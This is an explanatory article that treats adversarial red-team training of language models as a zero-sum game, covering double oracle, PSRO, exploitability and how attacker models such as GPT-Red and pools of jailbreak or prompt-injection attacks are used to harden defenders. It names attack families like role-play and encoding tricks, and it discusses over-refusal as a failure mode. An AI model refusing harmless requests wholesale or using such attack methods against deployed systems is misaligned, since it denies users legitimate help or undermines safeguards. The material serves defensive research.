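# Population-based adversarial training of language models as restricted-game solving

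## Attacking and defending a language model as a game

Population-based adversarial training is a method for making a language model harder to misuse. A developer repeatedly has attackers, usually other language models, write inputs meant to make the model misbehave, and then trains the model to resist the inputs that worked. The developer keeps a pool of attackers, attacks or earlier versions of the model instead of working only with the latest ones.

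The largest documented case dates from July 2026, when OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker it had trained against a varied set of defending models and then used in training GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that, in a rerun of a public red-teaming contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on an older model in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants. A contest between two adapting sides is a game in the mathematical sense, and game theorists have methods for solving games far too large to write down.

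### Attacks, judges and success rates

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use both methods to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. They can also use them to train a model as an attacker by changing only the examples or the reward.

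A jailbreak is an input that lets a user get round the restrictions on a model's outputs, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. Prompt injection exploits a different weakness, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, distinguish direct injections, where the user tries to override the developer's instructions, from indirect ones, where the attack is in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for somebody else. Red-teaming is the organised search for such flaws before outsiders find them. The attacker (or red team) is whatever writes the harmful inputs, and the defender (or blue team) is the model that has to withstand them.

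A judge decides whether an attack worked. The judge can be a person, a classifier, a second language model with instructions, or a short program that checks, for example, whether a secret number appears in the reply. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function that takes a prompt and a reply and returns 1 or 0. The attack success rate is then the share of attempts that score 1.

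Many papers report a success rate that counts a goal as reached if any one of a large number of attempts succeeds. Huang and colleagues sampled 392 replies per prompt, and with that many tries, a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 supposedly harmful requests without disguising them. They tried each request fifty times with randomness set high, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had measured 31% for the same model and requests, with one try per request and a slightly different judge. Wallace and colleagues use both measures in one paper, reporting the share of test cases with at least one success in one experiment and the average over attempts in another.

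Judges also make mistakes, and the mistakes need not cancel. If $\alpha$ is the attack's true success rate, the measured rate is on average $\alpha$ times the judge's hit rate plus $(1-\alpha)$ times its false-alarm rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that both truly fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge makes more false alarms than misses on the first model and more misses than false alarms on the second, so the first appears to fail 60% of the time and the second 46%. A training loop that takes its payoffs from this judge would prefer the second model even though both fail equally often.

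### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, strategies and payoffs, and the players here are an attacker and a defender. The attacker's simplest strategy is to send the same prompt every time. A richer strategy is an attacker model. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats the language model as a strategy that assigns probabilities to possible next sentences, given the conversation so far. In a single exchange with a fixed goal, an attacker model amounts to a probability distribution over prompts, and it can do no better against a given defender than the best prompt in that distribution. Over several turns, it can react to the defender's replies, which a fixed prompt cannot do. The rules may also restrict the attacker's moves. GPT-Red, for instance, could alter only one tool response or a few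 unprivileged files among everything its target would read.

The defender's strategies are the possible settings of its weights. The attacker's payoff is $u(a,d)$, the probability that the judge marks an attempt as successful when attacker $a$ meets defender $d$. The defender tries to keep this probability low, so its payoff is $-u(a,d)$. The two payoffs always add up to zero, which makes the game zero-sum. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets up the same contest with a score between −1 and 1 that the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower.

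A toy example with invented numbers illustrates the remaining concepts. Suppose there are two attacks, one that uses role-play and one that encodes the request in an unusual format, and two defenders, each trained against one of them. The entries are attack success rates.

| | Defender R (trained on role-play) | Defender E (trained on encoding) |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play attack | 10% | 60% |
| Encoding attack | 50% | 20% |

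A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given opponent. The attacker's best response is encoding against Defender R and role-play against Defender E. In every cell of the table, one side could do better by switching strategies, so the players randomise. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities for choosing among strategies. The defender's best mixture here is to choose R and E with equal probability, which holds either attack to 35%. The attacker can secure 35% against both defenders by using role-play with probability 3/8 and encoding with probability 5/8. The value of the game is therefore 35%, because the attacker can guarantee at least that much and the defender can prevent anything more. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value and mixed strategies that achieve it, a result that MathWorld's *Minimax Theorem*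 calls the fundamental theorem of game theory.

The pair of mixtures is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy while the other keeps to its own. Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from that condition. Add what the attacker could gain by switching to a best response to what the defender could gain by doing so. The current payoff cancels out of the sum, and for mixed strategies $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_D$ this leaves

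$$\text{Expl}(\sigma_A,\sigma_D)=\max_{a}\,u(a,\sigma_D)-\min_{d}\,u(\sigma_A,d).$$

Exploitability is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium, as *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) notes. Definitions differ by a factor of two. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software framework for research on games, calls the sum NashConv and defines exploitability as half of it. Ma and colleagues use the full sum, as in the formula above.

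Suppose a developer in the toy game has trained Defender R and tests it only with role-play. The measured success rate is 10%. But the attacker could switch to encoding and reach 50%, while the defender has nothing to gain by switching, so exploitability is 40 points. A defender can therefore be very exploitable even when the attacks used to test it rarely succeed. For a developer who releases a single model and leaves outsiders to study it, the main concern is the first term of the formula, the success rate of the best attack on that model.

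### The defender replies second

In each round the attacker sends a prompt and the defender reads it before replying, whereas in a payoff table both sides choose at once. The two descriptions are consistent if "strategy" is used in its full technical sense. *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (Holzman, 2012) defines a strategy as a complete set of instructions for every situation in which the player may have to move, so both players could hand their instructions to a referee, who would work out the result. A set of weights is a strategy in this sense because it determines the probability of every reply to every prompt before any prompt arrives.

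The order of moves still gives the defender an advantage, at least in theory. If the defender were a lookup table with a freely chosen reply for each prompt, the best reply to each prompt could be chosen separately, whichever prompts the attacker favoured. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, rely on this property to show that their version of the game has a unique equilibrium. In the toy example, such a defender would copy R's replies to role-play and E's replies to encoding. No attack would then succeed more than 20% of the time, compared with 35% for the coin flip, and the defender would have no reason to randomise.

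Unlike a lookup table, a real defender uses the same few billion weights to reply to every prompt, so training it against one attack also changes its replies to others, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. How much resistance to one kind of attack a model must give up to resist another is an empirical question. If the trade-offs are mild, one well-trained model can learn to resist the whole pool, but if they are severe, a mixture of defenders may do better than any single model that training can produce.

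A deployed model differs from the lookup table in a second way. In the derivation by Paulus and colleagues, the ideal reply may depend on whether the original request behind the prompt was harmful. A deployed model has to infer that from the wording and will sometimes be wrong.

### Why refusing everything is no solution

Under the payoff defined so far, the defender can play perfectly by refusing every request. No attacker succeeds and exploitability is zero, but the model is useless. The same problem occurs in milder forms, and OpenAI warns that a model can look safer simply because it refuses more or has become less capable. The game therefore has to penalize over-refusal (refusing acceptable requests) in some way.

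Liu and colleagues build a penalty for refusing harmless requests into the payoff. Their attacker receives a seed request, which may be harmful or harmless, and rewrites it. The goal is to make a harmful request stealthier, or to make a harmless one look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The attacker scores when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so a defender that refuses everything is penalized for refusing in every harmless round. A dataset determines the mix of harmful and harmless seeds, and a separate reward term discourages the attacker from turning a harmful request into a harmless one or the reverse.

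How cautious the defender should be then depends on the relative size of two rewards, $r_{\text{harm}}$ for avoiding harmful replies and $r_{\text{refusal}}$ for refusing in the right places. Suppose a prompt is harmful with probability $p$, and complying with a harmful prompt always produces a harmful reply. Refusal then has a higher expected reward than compliance when $p$ exceeds $r_{\text{refusal}}/(r_{\text{harm}}+2r_{\text{refusal}})$. With equal rewards, this threshold is one third. If $r_{\text{harm}}$ is four times $r_{\text{refusal}}$, the threshold falls to one sixth, and the model will refuse many more innocent users. The developer has to choose the ratio, since game theory doesn't determine which one is right, and the equilibrium changes with that choice.

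Other designs discourage over-refusal differently. Paulus and colleagues reward the defender for complying with harmless requests and for answering harmful ones with safe information on a related subject. They also drop the requirement that the two sides' rewards be exact opposites. Wallace and colleagues train agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and email. They reward the defender for resisting an injected instruction and for finishing the user's original task, so an agent that stops work as soon as it sees a suspicious sentence gets little reward. They still test for over-refusal separately, which seems wise because a reward covers only the tasks that somebody thought to include.

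### The size of the full game

Von Neumann's theorem requires finitely many strategies, and games with infinitely many can lack a value. The game between attackers and language models meets this condition because prompts have a maximum length and computers store model weights with limited precision. In principle, one could list every prompt down the side of a table and every defender along the top, fill in the success rates, and solve the game.

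The full payoff table, with a row for each prompt and a column for each possible defender, is too large to write out. Modern models use vocabularies of roughly 100,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{100}$ different prompts of just twenty tokens, compared with some $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but if only one in $10^{50}$ made sense, $10^{50}$ would remain. There are even more columns. Paulus and colleagues train defenders with 7 and 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. At 16 bits per weight, the number of possible settings for the smaller one has about 34 billion digits. If the rows are attacker models of similar size instead of prompts, there are about as many rows as columns.

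Replies are random, so the success rate in each entry of the table has to be estimated from repeated attempts. With 100 attempts and a true rate of 35%, the standard error is nearly 5 percentage points. At 100 attempts per entry, even a modest table of 100 attackers by 100 defenders would take a million attempts, and the judge would have to rule on each one.

Exploitability has the same problem, since the maximum and minimum in its formula range over all strategies. If researchers hold one side fixed, though, the other side faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) uses this to train an approximate best response where nobody can compute an exact one. The trained opponent may be weaker than the true best response, so apart from sampling error the resulting figure is a lower bound on exploitability, and a weak attacker makes the defender look safer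 than it is. The double-oracle method instead uses best responses to choose which few rows and columns of the table are worth writing down.

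## The double-oracle method, step by step

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) introduced the double-oracle method in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* to plan a robot's route across a mapped room where an opponent places hidden sensors. Each route is a row of the payoff table and each arrangement of sensors is a column. With two sensors and 100 possible positions, the table has 4,950 columns and far more rows. But a standard shortest-path algorithm quickly finds the best route against fixed sensor probabilities, and finding the best sensor arrangement against a fixed mixture of routes is also manageable. Procedures like these, which take the opponent's mixture and return a best response, are called oracles.

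### The algorithm

Each side starts with a pool of at least one strategy. For attackers and defenders, a round then has four steps.

1. Measure the success rate of every pooled attacker against every pooled defender, and find an equilibrium $(\sigma_A,\sigma_D)$ of this restricted game. Linear programming does this quickly for a small table. The two mixtures are the meta-strategies.
2. Call both oracles. The attacker's oracle looks for the best response to $\sigma_D$ among all attackers, inside or outside the pool. The defender's oracle does the same against $\sigma_A$.
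3. Stop if neither response does better than its own side's meta-strategy.
4. Otherwise, add the new responses to the pools and begin the next round.

The oracles' results also put bounds on the value $v$ of the full game. An attacker who plays $\sigma_A$ gets at least the success rate that the best defender concedes, and a defender who plays $\sigma_D$ concedes at most what the best attacker achieves:

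$$\min_{d}\,u(\sigma_A,d)\;\le\;v\;\le\;\max_{a}\,u(a,\sigma_D).$$

The distance between the two bounds is the exploitability of the pair. McMahan and colleagues stop once it falls below a chosen tolerance, so they always know how far the current answer could be from the true value.

On the robot maps, which had 16 to 328 possible sensor placements, the double-oracle method needed between 14 and 47 rounds. It solved one map with 135 by 113 cells and 92 placements in 18 seconds, while a linear program for the whole game took 8,713 seconds, partly because the solver ran short of memory. The method saves time because it never adds many of the strategies to a pool, such as routes that take the robot far out of its way.

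### A worked example

The following table gives invented success rates for four attacks and four defenders.

| | d1 | d2 | d3 | d4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| a2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| a3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| a4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Suppose the pools start with only a1 and d1. The restricted game then has one entry, an attack success rate of 0.8. The attacker already has the best reply to d1, but the defender can lower the rate to 0.1 by switching to d2, so d2 joins the defender's pool. In round 2 the defender plays d2, and the attacker's oracle finds a2, which succeeds against d2 at a rate of 0.7.

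Round 3 is the first in which both sides randomise. If the attacker plays a1 with probability $x$ and a2 otherwise, the success rate is $0.2+0.6x$ against d1 and $0.7-0.6x$ against d2. These rates are equal, at 0.45, when $x=5/12$. The defender's best mixture is half d1 and half d2, which also gives 0.45. No attack in the full table does better than 0.45 against this mixture, but d3 would lower the success rate of the attacker's mixture to 0.3, so d3 enters the restricted game.

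With d3 available, the defender drops d1 and d2 altogether, because d3 alone holds both pooled attacks to 0.3. This opens the way for a3, which succeeds 60% of the time against d3. (The attacker has many equilibrium mixtures in round 4, with anything from 1/6 to 2/3 on a1, but exploitability is the same for all of them.)

| Round | Attacker pool | Defender pool | Restricted value | Best attack on $\sigma_D$ | Best defence against $\sigma_A$ | Exploitability |
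|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 | d1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 (d2) | 0.7 |
| 2 | a1 | d1, d2 | 0.1 | 0.7 (a2) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | a1, a2 | d1, d2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.3 (d3) | 0.15 |
| 4 | a1, a2 | d1, d2, d3 | 0.3 | 0.6 (a3) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | a1, a2, a3 | d1, d2, d3 | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0 |

In round 5 the attacker plays a1, a2 and a3 with probabilities 10/33, 14/33 and 9/33, which gives a success rate of 21/55, or about 0.382, against each pooled defender. The defender plays d1, d2 and d3 with probabilities 3/11, 3/11 and 5/11, and each pooled attack again succeeds at a rate of 21/55. Of the strategies outside the pools, a4 would have a success rate of only 0.355 against the defender's mixture, and d4 would allow the attacker's mixture a success rate of 0.4. Neither would improve its side's result, so the method stops with nine of the full game's sixteen entries in its payoff matrix.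 In a table this small, an oracle can read along a row or column to find the best response. In a large game, the oracle has to be a search or training run that finds a good response without listing every alternative.

The double-oracle method finds the best mixture of defenders, but its final pool may not contain the best single model. Here it left out d4, which is the best choice for a developer who has to release only one model. No attack on d4 succeeds more than 40% of the time, whereas the best attacks on d1, d2 and d3 succeed 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The final mixture is slightly better, at 38.2%, but only if the developer can draw a defender at random for each attempt and the attacker can't tell which one was drawn. An exact oracle never returns d4 because, against every mixture of attacks, at least one of the three specialists does better.

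### Why the method stops

If each side has finitely many strategies, every restricted game is solved exactly, and both oracles return true best responses, then the method stops after finitely many rounds, and the final pair of mixtures is a Nash equilibrium of the full game.

The method always terminates on a finite game. Let $v_t$ be the value of the restricted game in round $t$. Because $(\sigma_A,\sigma_D)$ is an equilibrium of that game, no attacker in the pool scores more than $v_t$ against $\sigma_D$, so any attacker that does must come from outside the pool. Likewise, any defender that concedes less than $v_t$ to $\sigma_A$ must be new. Every round that doesn't end the process therefore adds at least one new strategy, and a finite game has only finitely many to add.

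To see why the method is correct, suppose that neither oracle finds an improvement. Then no attacker in the full game gets more than $v_t$ against $\sigma_D$, and no defender concedes less than $v_t$ to $\sigma_A$. The maximum and minimum in the exploitability formula therefore both equal $v_t$, so exploitability is zero. The algorithm has explicitly checked only a few rows and columns, but the two oracle calls have shown that none of the others would be an improvement.

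The proof also implies a limit on the number of additions. If the full game has $|A|$ attackers and $|D|$ defenders, and the starting pools contain $|A_0|$ attackers and $|D_0|$ defenders, the method can make at most $|A|-|A_0|+|D|-|D_0|$ additions. *CAP-DO* (2026) derives this bound for a version with learned starting pools. The example needed four of a possible six additions. The bound has no practical value in a game with $10^{100}$ prompts, and McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower than solving the game directly if every strategy ends up in a pool. That can happen even in a game as small as rock-paper-scissors, whose only equilibrium uses all three moves equally, so both pools must contain all three before the method can stop.

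Everything here depends on exact oracles, since an oracle that overlooks an improving attack can end the loop too early.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to games where a strategy is a trained neural network, and called the result policy-space response oracles (PSRO). A policy is a rule, here a network, that chooses an action in each situation. The loop starts with one policy per player that acts at random. To train a new policy for one player, PSRO repeatedly draws an opponent from the other player's pool according to the current meta-strategy, plays a game against it, and updates the learner by reinforcement learning. The opponents in the pool don't change while the learner trains. PSRO then adds the new policy to that player's pool and simulates games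 to fill in the missing entries of the payoff matrix.

In *Policy Space Response Oracles*, Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) list three differences from the original method. The oracle may be any procedure that finds a good response, the payoffs are estimates from simulation, and the meta-strategy need not be a Nash equilibrium. The number of new simulations grows with the size of the pools. If each pool has $K$ members and gains one more, there are $2K+1$ new pairings to play.

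Several older methods are special cases of PSRO with different meta-strategies. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives iterated best response, in which each side trains only against the other side's latest version. Weighting all past opponents equally gives fictitious play, a method from 1951, and using the equilibrium of the restricted game gives double oracle.

In the four-by-four example, iterated best response cycles forever without reaching a3 or d3. The best defence against a1 is d2, the best attack on d2 is a2, the best defence against a2 is d1, and the best attack on d1 is a1. Both sides appear to make progress at every step because each new strategy soundly beats the last opponent, and each new attack succeeds 70% or 80% of the time against the defender it targets. Researchers who evolve competing populations of programs met the same problem. As Bighashdel and colleagues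 recount, traits disappeared when they stopped being useful and were missing when they became useful again. One response, published in 2003, was an archive called a Nash memory, which keeps the strategies needed for an equilibrium.

Training against an equilibrium meta-strategy can still work poorly, because the equilibrium often gives most of the pool zero probability. In round 4 of the example, the defender puts all its weight on d3. An attacker trained at that point gets no practice against d1 or d2, and a3 succeeds only 20% of the time against either. Lanctot and colleagues therefore proposed projected replicator dynamics, a way of computing meta-strategies that guarantees every policy in the pool a minimum probability.

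Whether this helps depends on the game. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared several meta-strategies on 13-card Goofspiel, a game of simultaneous bids, giving each method the same amount of play. They measured population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the pooled strategies can reach. After about 154 million steps of play, it was 0.366 with projected replicator dynamics and 0.193 with the restricted equilibrium.

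*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) applied the scheme to security analysts who receive more intrusion alerts than they can investigate. The defender's policy chooses which alerts to examine within a budget, and the attacker's policy chooses attacks that are likely to escape examination. Both sides compute their best responses with reinforcement learning. The attacker knows the probabilities of the defender's choices but not the choice made in the current round, and a mixed strategy is meant to hold up against an opponent with that knowledge. On intrusion and fraud data, the defender's resulting policies did better than alternative ways of ranking alerts.

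### When a new round makes things worse

Exploitability in the example falls from 0.7 to 0.6 to 0.15, then doubles to 0.3 in round 4. The calculation is correct. Adding d3 lets the defender lower the success rate of the attacks in the pool from 45% to 30%, which is an improvement within the restricted game. But doing so makes the defender vulnerable to a3, which isn't in the pool yet. The developer is worse off, because the success rate of the best possible attack has risen from 45% to 60%.

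The setback can be much worse. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a game with three strategies per side in which exploitability rises from 2 to 4 after one round. In a version with nine strategies, it rises in every round except the last. In large games, people stop PSRO when their computing budget runs out, long before it converges, so the final mixture can be more exploitable than the initial one.

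One simple precaution is to keep the best mixture found so far. With exact oracles, the developer in the example would know after round 4 that the even mixture of d1 and d2 has a worst case of 45%, and could go on using it. Anytime double oracle, which McAleer and colleagues introduced, gets more out of the same pools. It solves a separate game for each side, in which that side is limited to its pool while its opponent may use any strategy at all. For the defender's pool $D_t$, this means choosing

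$$\sigma_D^t=\arg\min_{\sigma\in\Delta(D_t)}\;\max_{a\in A}\,u(a,\sigma),$$

where $\Delta(D_t)$ is the set of mixtures over the pool and $A$ contains all attackers. The attacker solves the mirror image of this problem. Each oracle then responds to the opponent's mixture as before.

The lowest exploitability the defender can achieve with its pool can't rise from one round to the next, because the new pool contains everything in the old one and the defender can always repeat its old mixture. For the same reason, the attacker's guaranteed minimum can't fall.

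In the four-by-four example, the anytime method adds the same strategies in the same order but mixes them differently, and exploitability falls from 0.7 to 0.35, 0.15, 0.082 and finally 0. In round 4 the defender already plays d1, d2 and d3 with probabilities 3/11, 3/11 and 5/11, because the calculation takes a3 into account before a3 is in the attacker's pool. The defender's worst case is then 38.2%, compared with 60% under ordinary double oracle.

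The method can also get stuck when best responses tie, a weakness that McAleer and colleagues mention. In round 2 of the example, the anytime defender mixes d1 and d2 equally, and a1 and a2 tie as best responses. If the oracle returns a1, which is already in the pool, neither pool grows and the method is stuck at 0.35. The oracle must therefore return a new best response whenever there is one. This is easy to ensure in a table but harder when the oracle is a training run that may rediscover an old strategy.

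In a small game, linear programming can solve the half-restricted problems. In a larger one, the restricted side can use a no-regret algorithm to adjust its weights gradually against a series of best responses. The average result of such an algorithm approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If each half-restricted problem is solved to within $\epsilon$, exploitability rises by at most $2\epsilon$ in a round. Anytime PSRO makes the no-regret approach practical by training a single opponent throughout the round while the weights on the pool change. Because this opponent is only an approximate best response at any moment, the formal guarantee no longer applies.

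In the 2022 experiments, exploitability rarely rose under anytime PSRO. In a continuous-action game where ordinary PSRO was known to struggle, ordinary PSRO became more exploitable than its random starting point and took about five million episodes to return to that level, while anytime PSRO stayed below it throughout. In Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, the two methods performed about equally when neural networks supplied the best responses, though anytime PSRO's exploitability curve was smoother.

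The later Goofspiel comparison by Zhang and colleagues suggests that anytime PSRO's advantage is greatest early in a run. After 38 million steps, population exploitability was 0.223 for anytime PSRO and 0.411 for PSRO with the restricted equilibrium. After 154 million steps, the two were nearly equal, at 0.191 and 0.193. The early advantage suits a method designed for people who have to stop training early, but these results don't show that it produces a better final result.

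Anytime PSRO guarantees that the solution won't get worse, but not that it will improve. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that the method still adds one deterministic best response at a time, and that some equilibria need a great many of them. One example is a version of rock-paper-scissors with an odd number of moves arranged in a circle, where each move beats one neighbour and loses to the other. The only equilibrium plays every move equally, so the pool must eventually contain them all. (The number must be odd, because the six-move game printed in the paper also has an equilibrium that uses only every second move.) Self-Play PSRO adds a randomised strategy in each round alongside the best response, since one good mixture can replace many pure strategies. In the paper's experiments, this often lowered exploitability much faster.

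### Games with infinitely many strategies

The termination proof relies on counting strategies, so it doesn't apply to a game with infinitely many. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) replaces the counting argument with two conditions. Each player's strategies must form a compact set, meaning a closed and bounded set of points, each described by finitely many real numbers, and the payoff must change continuously with both strategies. The restricted solutions and best responses must still be exact.

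Under these conditions, for any $\epsilon > 0$, the method reaches an $\epsilon$-equilibrium after finitely many rounds, with mixtures that use finitely many strategies. In an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, neither side can gain more than $\epsilon$ by switching. If $\epsilon = 0$, the method may run forever, and its mixtures may alternate between different equilibria, but some subsequence of them always converges, and every convergent subsequence has an equilibrium as its limit.

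The reason is that an infinite sequence of points in a bounded region has to cluster somewhere, so new best responses eventually land very close to strategies already in the pool. By continuity, such a response earns almost the same as its neighbour, and no pooled strategy gains anything against the restricted equilibrium. The gain from new responses therefore shrinks towards zero. Adam and colleagues add that the gain need not shrink steadily, just as in the finite example.

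An idealised language model can meet these conditions. Suppose each weight can take any real value in a bounded interval and the model is dense, meaning every token passes through all the weights. If the model samples its tokens from the probabilities it computes, an attack's success rate varies continuously with the weights. The theorem no longer applies if the model always picks the most likely token, because a tiny change in the weights can then flip a reply from refusal to compliance.

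The theorem doesn't cover how fast the method converges, which Adam and colleagues left as an open problem. In two small games with one-dimensional strategies, double oracle approached the value of the game far sooner than fictitious play. In a game of dividing troops among three battlefields, it converged much faster from a starting pool of three well-chosen strategies than from a random point.

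This result doesn't cover games in which the attacker's and defender's rewards don't sum to zero, such as the one Paulus and colleagues use. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) extends the method to such games, but their restricted games are harder to solve because no efficient general method is known for finding an equilibrium in them.

### How many rounds it can take

In practice, double oracle often gives strong play after tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games far too large to list. But this is not guaranteed. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) constructs games with short descriptions in which the method provably needs exponentially many rounds.

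In their central example, two players each name a whole number below $n$. The player with the higher number wins one point, or two points if it is higher by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both name the largest number allowed. The best response to any smaller number is the next one up, which earns two points, while a bigger jump earns only one. If the largest number in the pools is 10, the restricted equilibrium is for both players to name 10, so both oracles return 11, and the next round adds 12. From a random start, the method adds a constant fraction of all $n$ numbers on average.

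The players can name their numbers one binary digit at a time without seeing each other's choices. With $k$ digits there are $2^k$ numbers, but the game can be described with a number of states proportional to $k$. Adding one digit barely lengthens the description but doubles the expected number of rounds. Similarly, adding one token to a prompt hardly changes the description of the game but multiplies the number of possible prompts by the size of the vocabulary.

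Zhang and Sandholm give five such results under different conditions, and in each the method needs about $2^k$ rounds. "Worst case" in the table means that the choice is the one that prolongs the run most. A game is tree-shaped if only one sequence of moves leads to each position.

| Type of game | Strategies per player in the smallest equilibrium | Starting strategies | Choice among ties | Gap that remains until then |
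|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, state visible | about $2^k$ | any | any | very small, about $2^{-k}$ |
| Zero-sum, state hidden | 1 | random | no ties occur | constant |
| Zero-sum, state visible | 1 | random | worst-case best responses | constant |
| Not zero-sum, tree-shaped, state partly hidden | 1 | worst case | worst-case restricted equilibria | about $1/k$ |
| Zero-sum, tree-shaped, state visible | 2 | worst case | worst case for both | about $1/k$ |

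The first result is the mildest, since the game has no small equilibrium and the method gets within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium in about $1/\epsilon$ rounds. The number-naming game is the most troubling. Its equilibrium uses a single strategy per player, there are no ties for a better rule to break, and even a rough approximation takes exponentially long. The last result is the most fragile, because it disappears if the method adds a response only when it improves the payoff by some minimum amount. The other four results still hold under that change.

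These results concern double oracle with an equilibrium meta-strategy. Zhang and colleagues proved that switching to another meta-strategy doesn't avoid the problem in general if the new one depends only on the payoffs in the restricted game. For every such rule, every starting strategy and every size $N$, they construct an $N$-by-$N$ zero-sum game in which PSRO, even with exact oracles, either fails to find an equilibrium or adds every strategy before finding one. Some of these games have equilibria that use only a few strategies. A rule with access to the full payoff table would find one in a few rounds, but the restricted payoffs alone don't show which missing strategies matter.

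Their algorithm, Global PSRO, uses part of its budget to look outside the restricted game. It trains a batch of candidates against different mixtures of the pool and estimates what the population exploitability would be after adding each one. It then adds the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent trained to make that estimate. On 13-card Goofspiel, Global PSRO reached a population exploitability of 0.046, compared with 0.191 for anytime PSRO on the same budget. On Kuhn poker, ordinary PSRO did as well or slightly better, because the game is small enough for the restricted game to resemble the full one after a few rounds.

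Better bounds depend on how large the pools grow. Online double oracle adjusts its mixtures slightly after each round of play instead of solving each restricted game from scratch. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) gives the method's error after $T$ rounds as of order $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$, where $k$ is now the size of the larger final pool. The bound doesn't include the total number of strategies, so a game with $10^{100}$ rows could be easy if a few dozen strategies were enough. But $k$ is known only once the run is over, and in the worst cases above it is as large as the full game.

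## How each step appears in language-model training

In language-model training, fine-tuning serves as the oracle. Saved models or prompts form the pool, and the meta-strategy is the rule for drawing training opponents from it. These correspondences are approximate, and many systems leave out a step.

| Double-oracle method | Counterpart in training | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A round of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, or an instruction asking a model for better attacks | Nobody knows how far the result falls short of a best response |
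| Pool | Checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) or an archive of successful prompts | Developers may keep only a few members |
| Payoff matrix | Cross-play between attackers and defenders from different stages | Entries are estimates from an imperfect judge, and many systems never use them in training |
| Meta-strategy | The probabilities for drawing opponents during training | Developers usually fix the rule in advance |
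| Stopping test | A fixed number of rounds, or a shortage of successful attacks | Stopping doesn't show that no better attack exists |

An exact oracle searches over all strategies in each round, while a training run usually starts from the latest checkpoint and adjusts it for a limited number of steps. This makes the training run a weaker oracle, but it can also retain the effects of earlier rounds, so a defender that trains on new attacks may keep some of its resistance to old ones.

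The choice between storing prompts and storing models depends partly on the available storage and compute. An archived prompt takes almost no space, but it stays the same however the defender replies. A saved attacker can write new prompts for a new defender and react to its answers, but running it takes compute. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, used 56 GPUs to train an attacker and a defender with 9 billion weights each, and 16 of those GPUs only ran past versions of the two models.

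The stopping test carries over least well to language-model training, since a training run may find no improvement only because it was too short or badly tuned. Bighashdel and colleagues mention a suitably qualified name for the result, a "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium, which means "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE".

### Three rules for choosing opponents

The simplest rule trains each side against the other's latest version and needs no pool. This is iterated best response, which cycles through a1, d2, a2 and d1 forever in the previous section's four-by-four example.

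The circle never reaches d3, because d3 is the best defence only when the defender must handle both a1 and a2, rather than either one alone. Until the defender uses d3, the attacker has no incentive to find a3.

Giving every past opponent equal weight stops the cycling. This rule is close to fictitious play, and the developer must keep all the checkpoints but doesn't have to test them against each other. To compute equilibrium weights, as in double oracle, the developer also needs the payoff matrix. The next table compares the rules on the same example, starting from a1 and d1. Under equal weighting, each side saves one checkpoint per round, even if it repeats an old strategy. Ties go to the strategy listed first.

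| Opponents in training | Round that finds d3 | Round that finds a3 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest only, for both sides | never | never |
| All past opponents equally, for both sides | 5 | 12 |
| All past attackers equally for the defender, latest defender for the attacker | 4 | 5 |
| Equilibrium mixture, for both sides | 3 | 4 |

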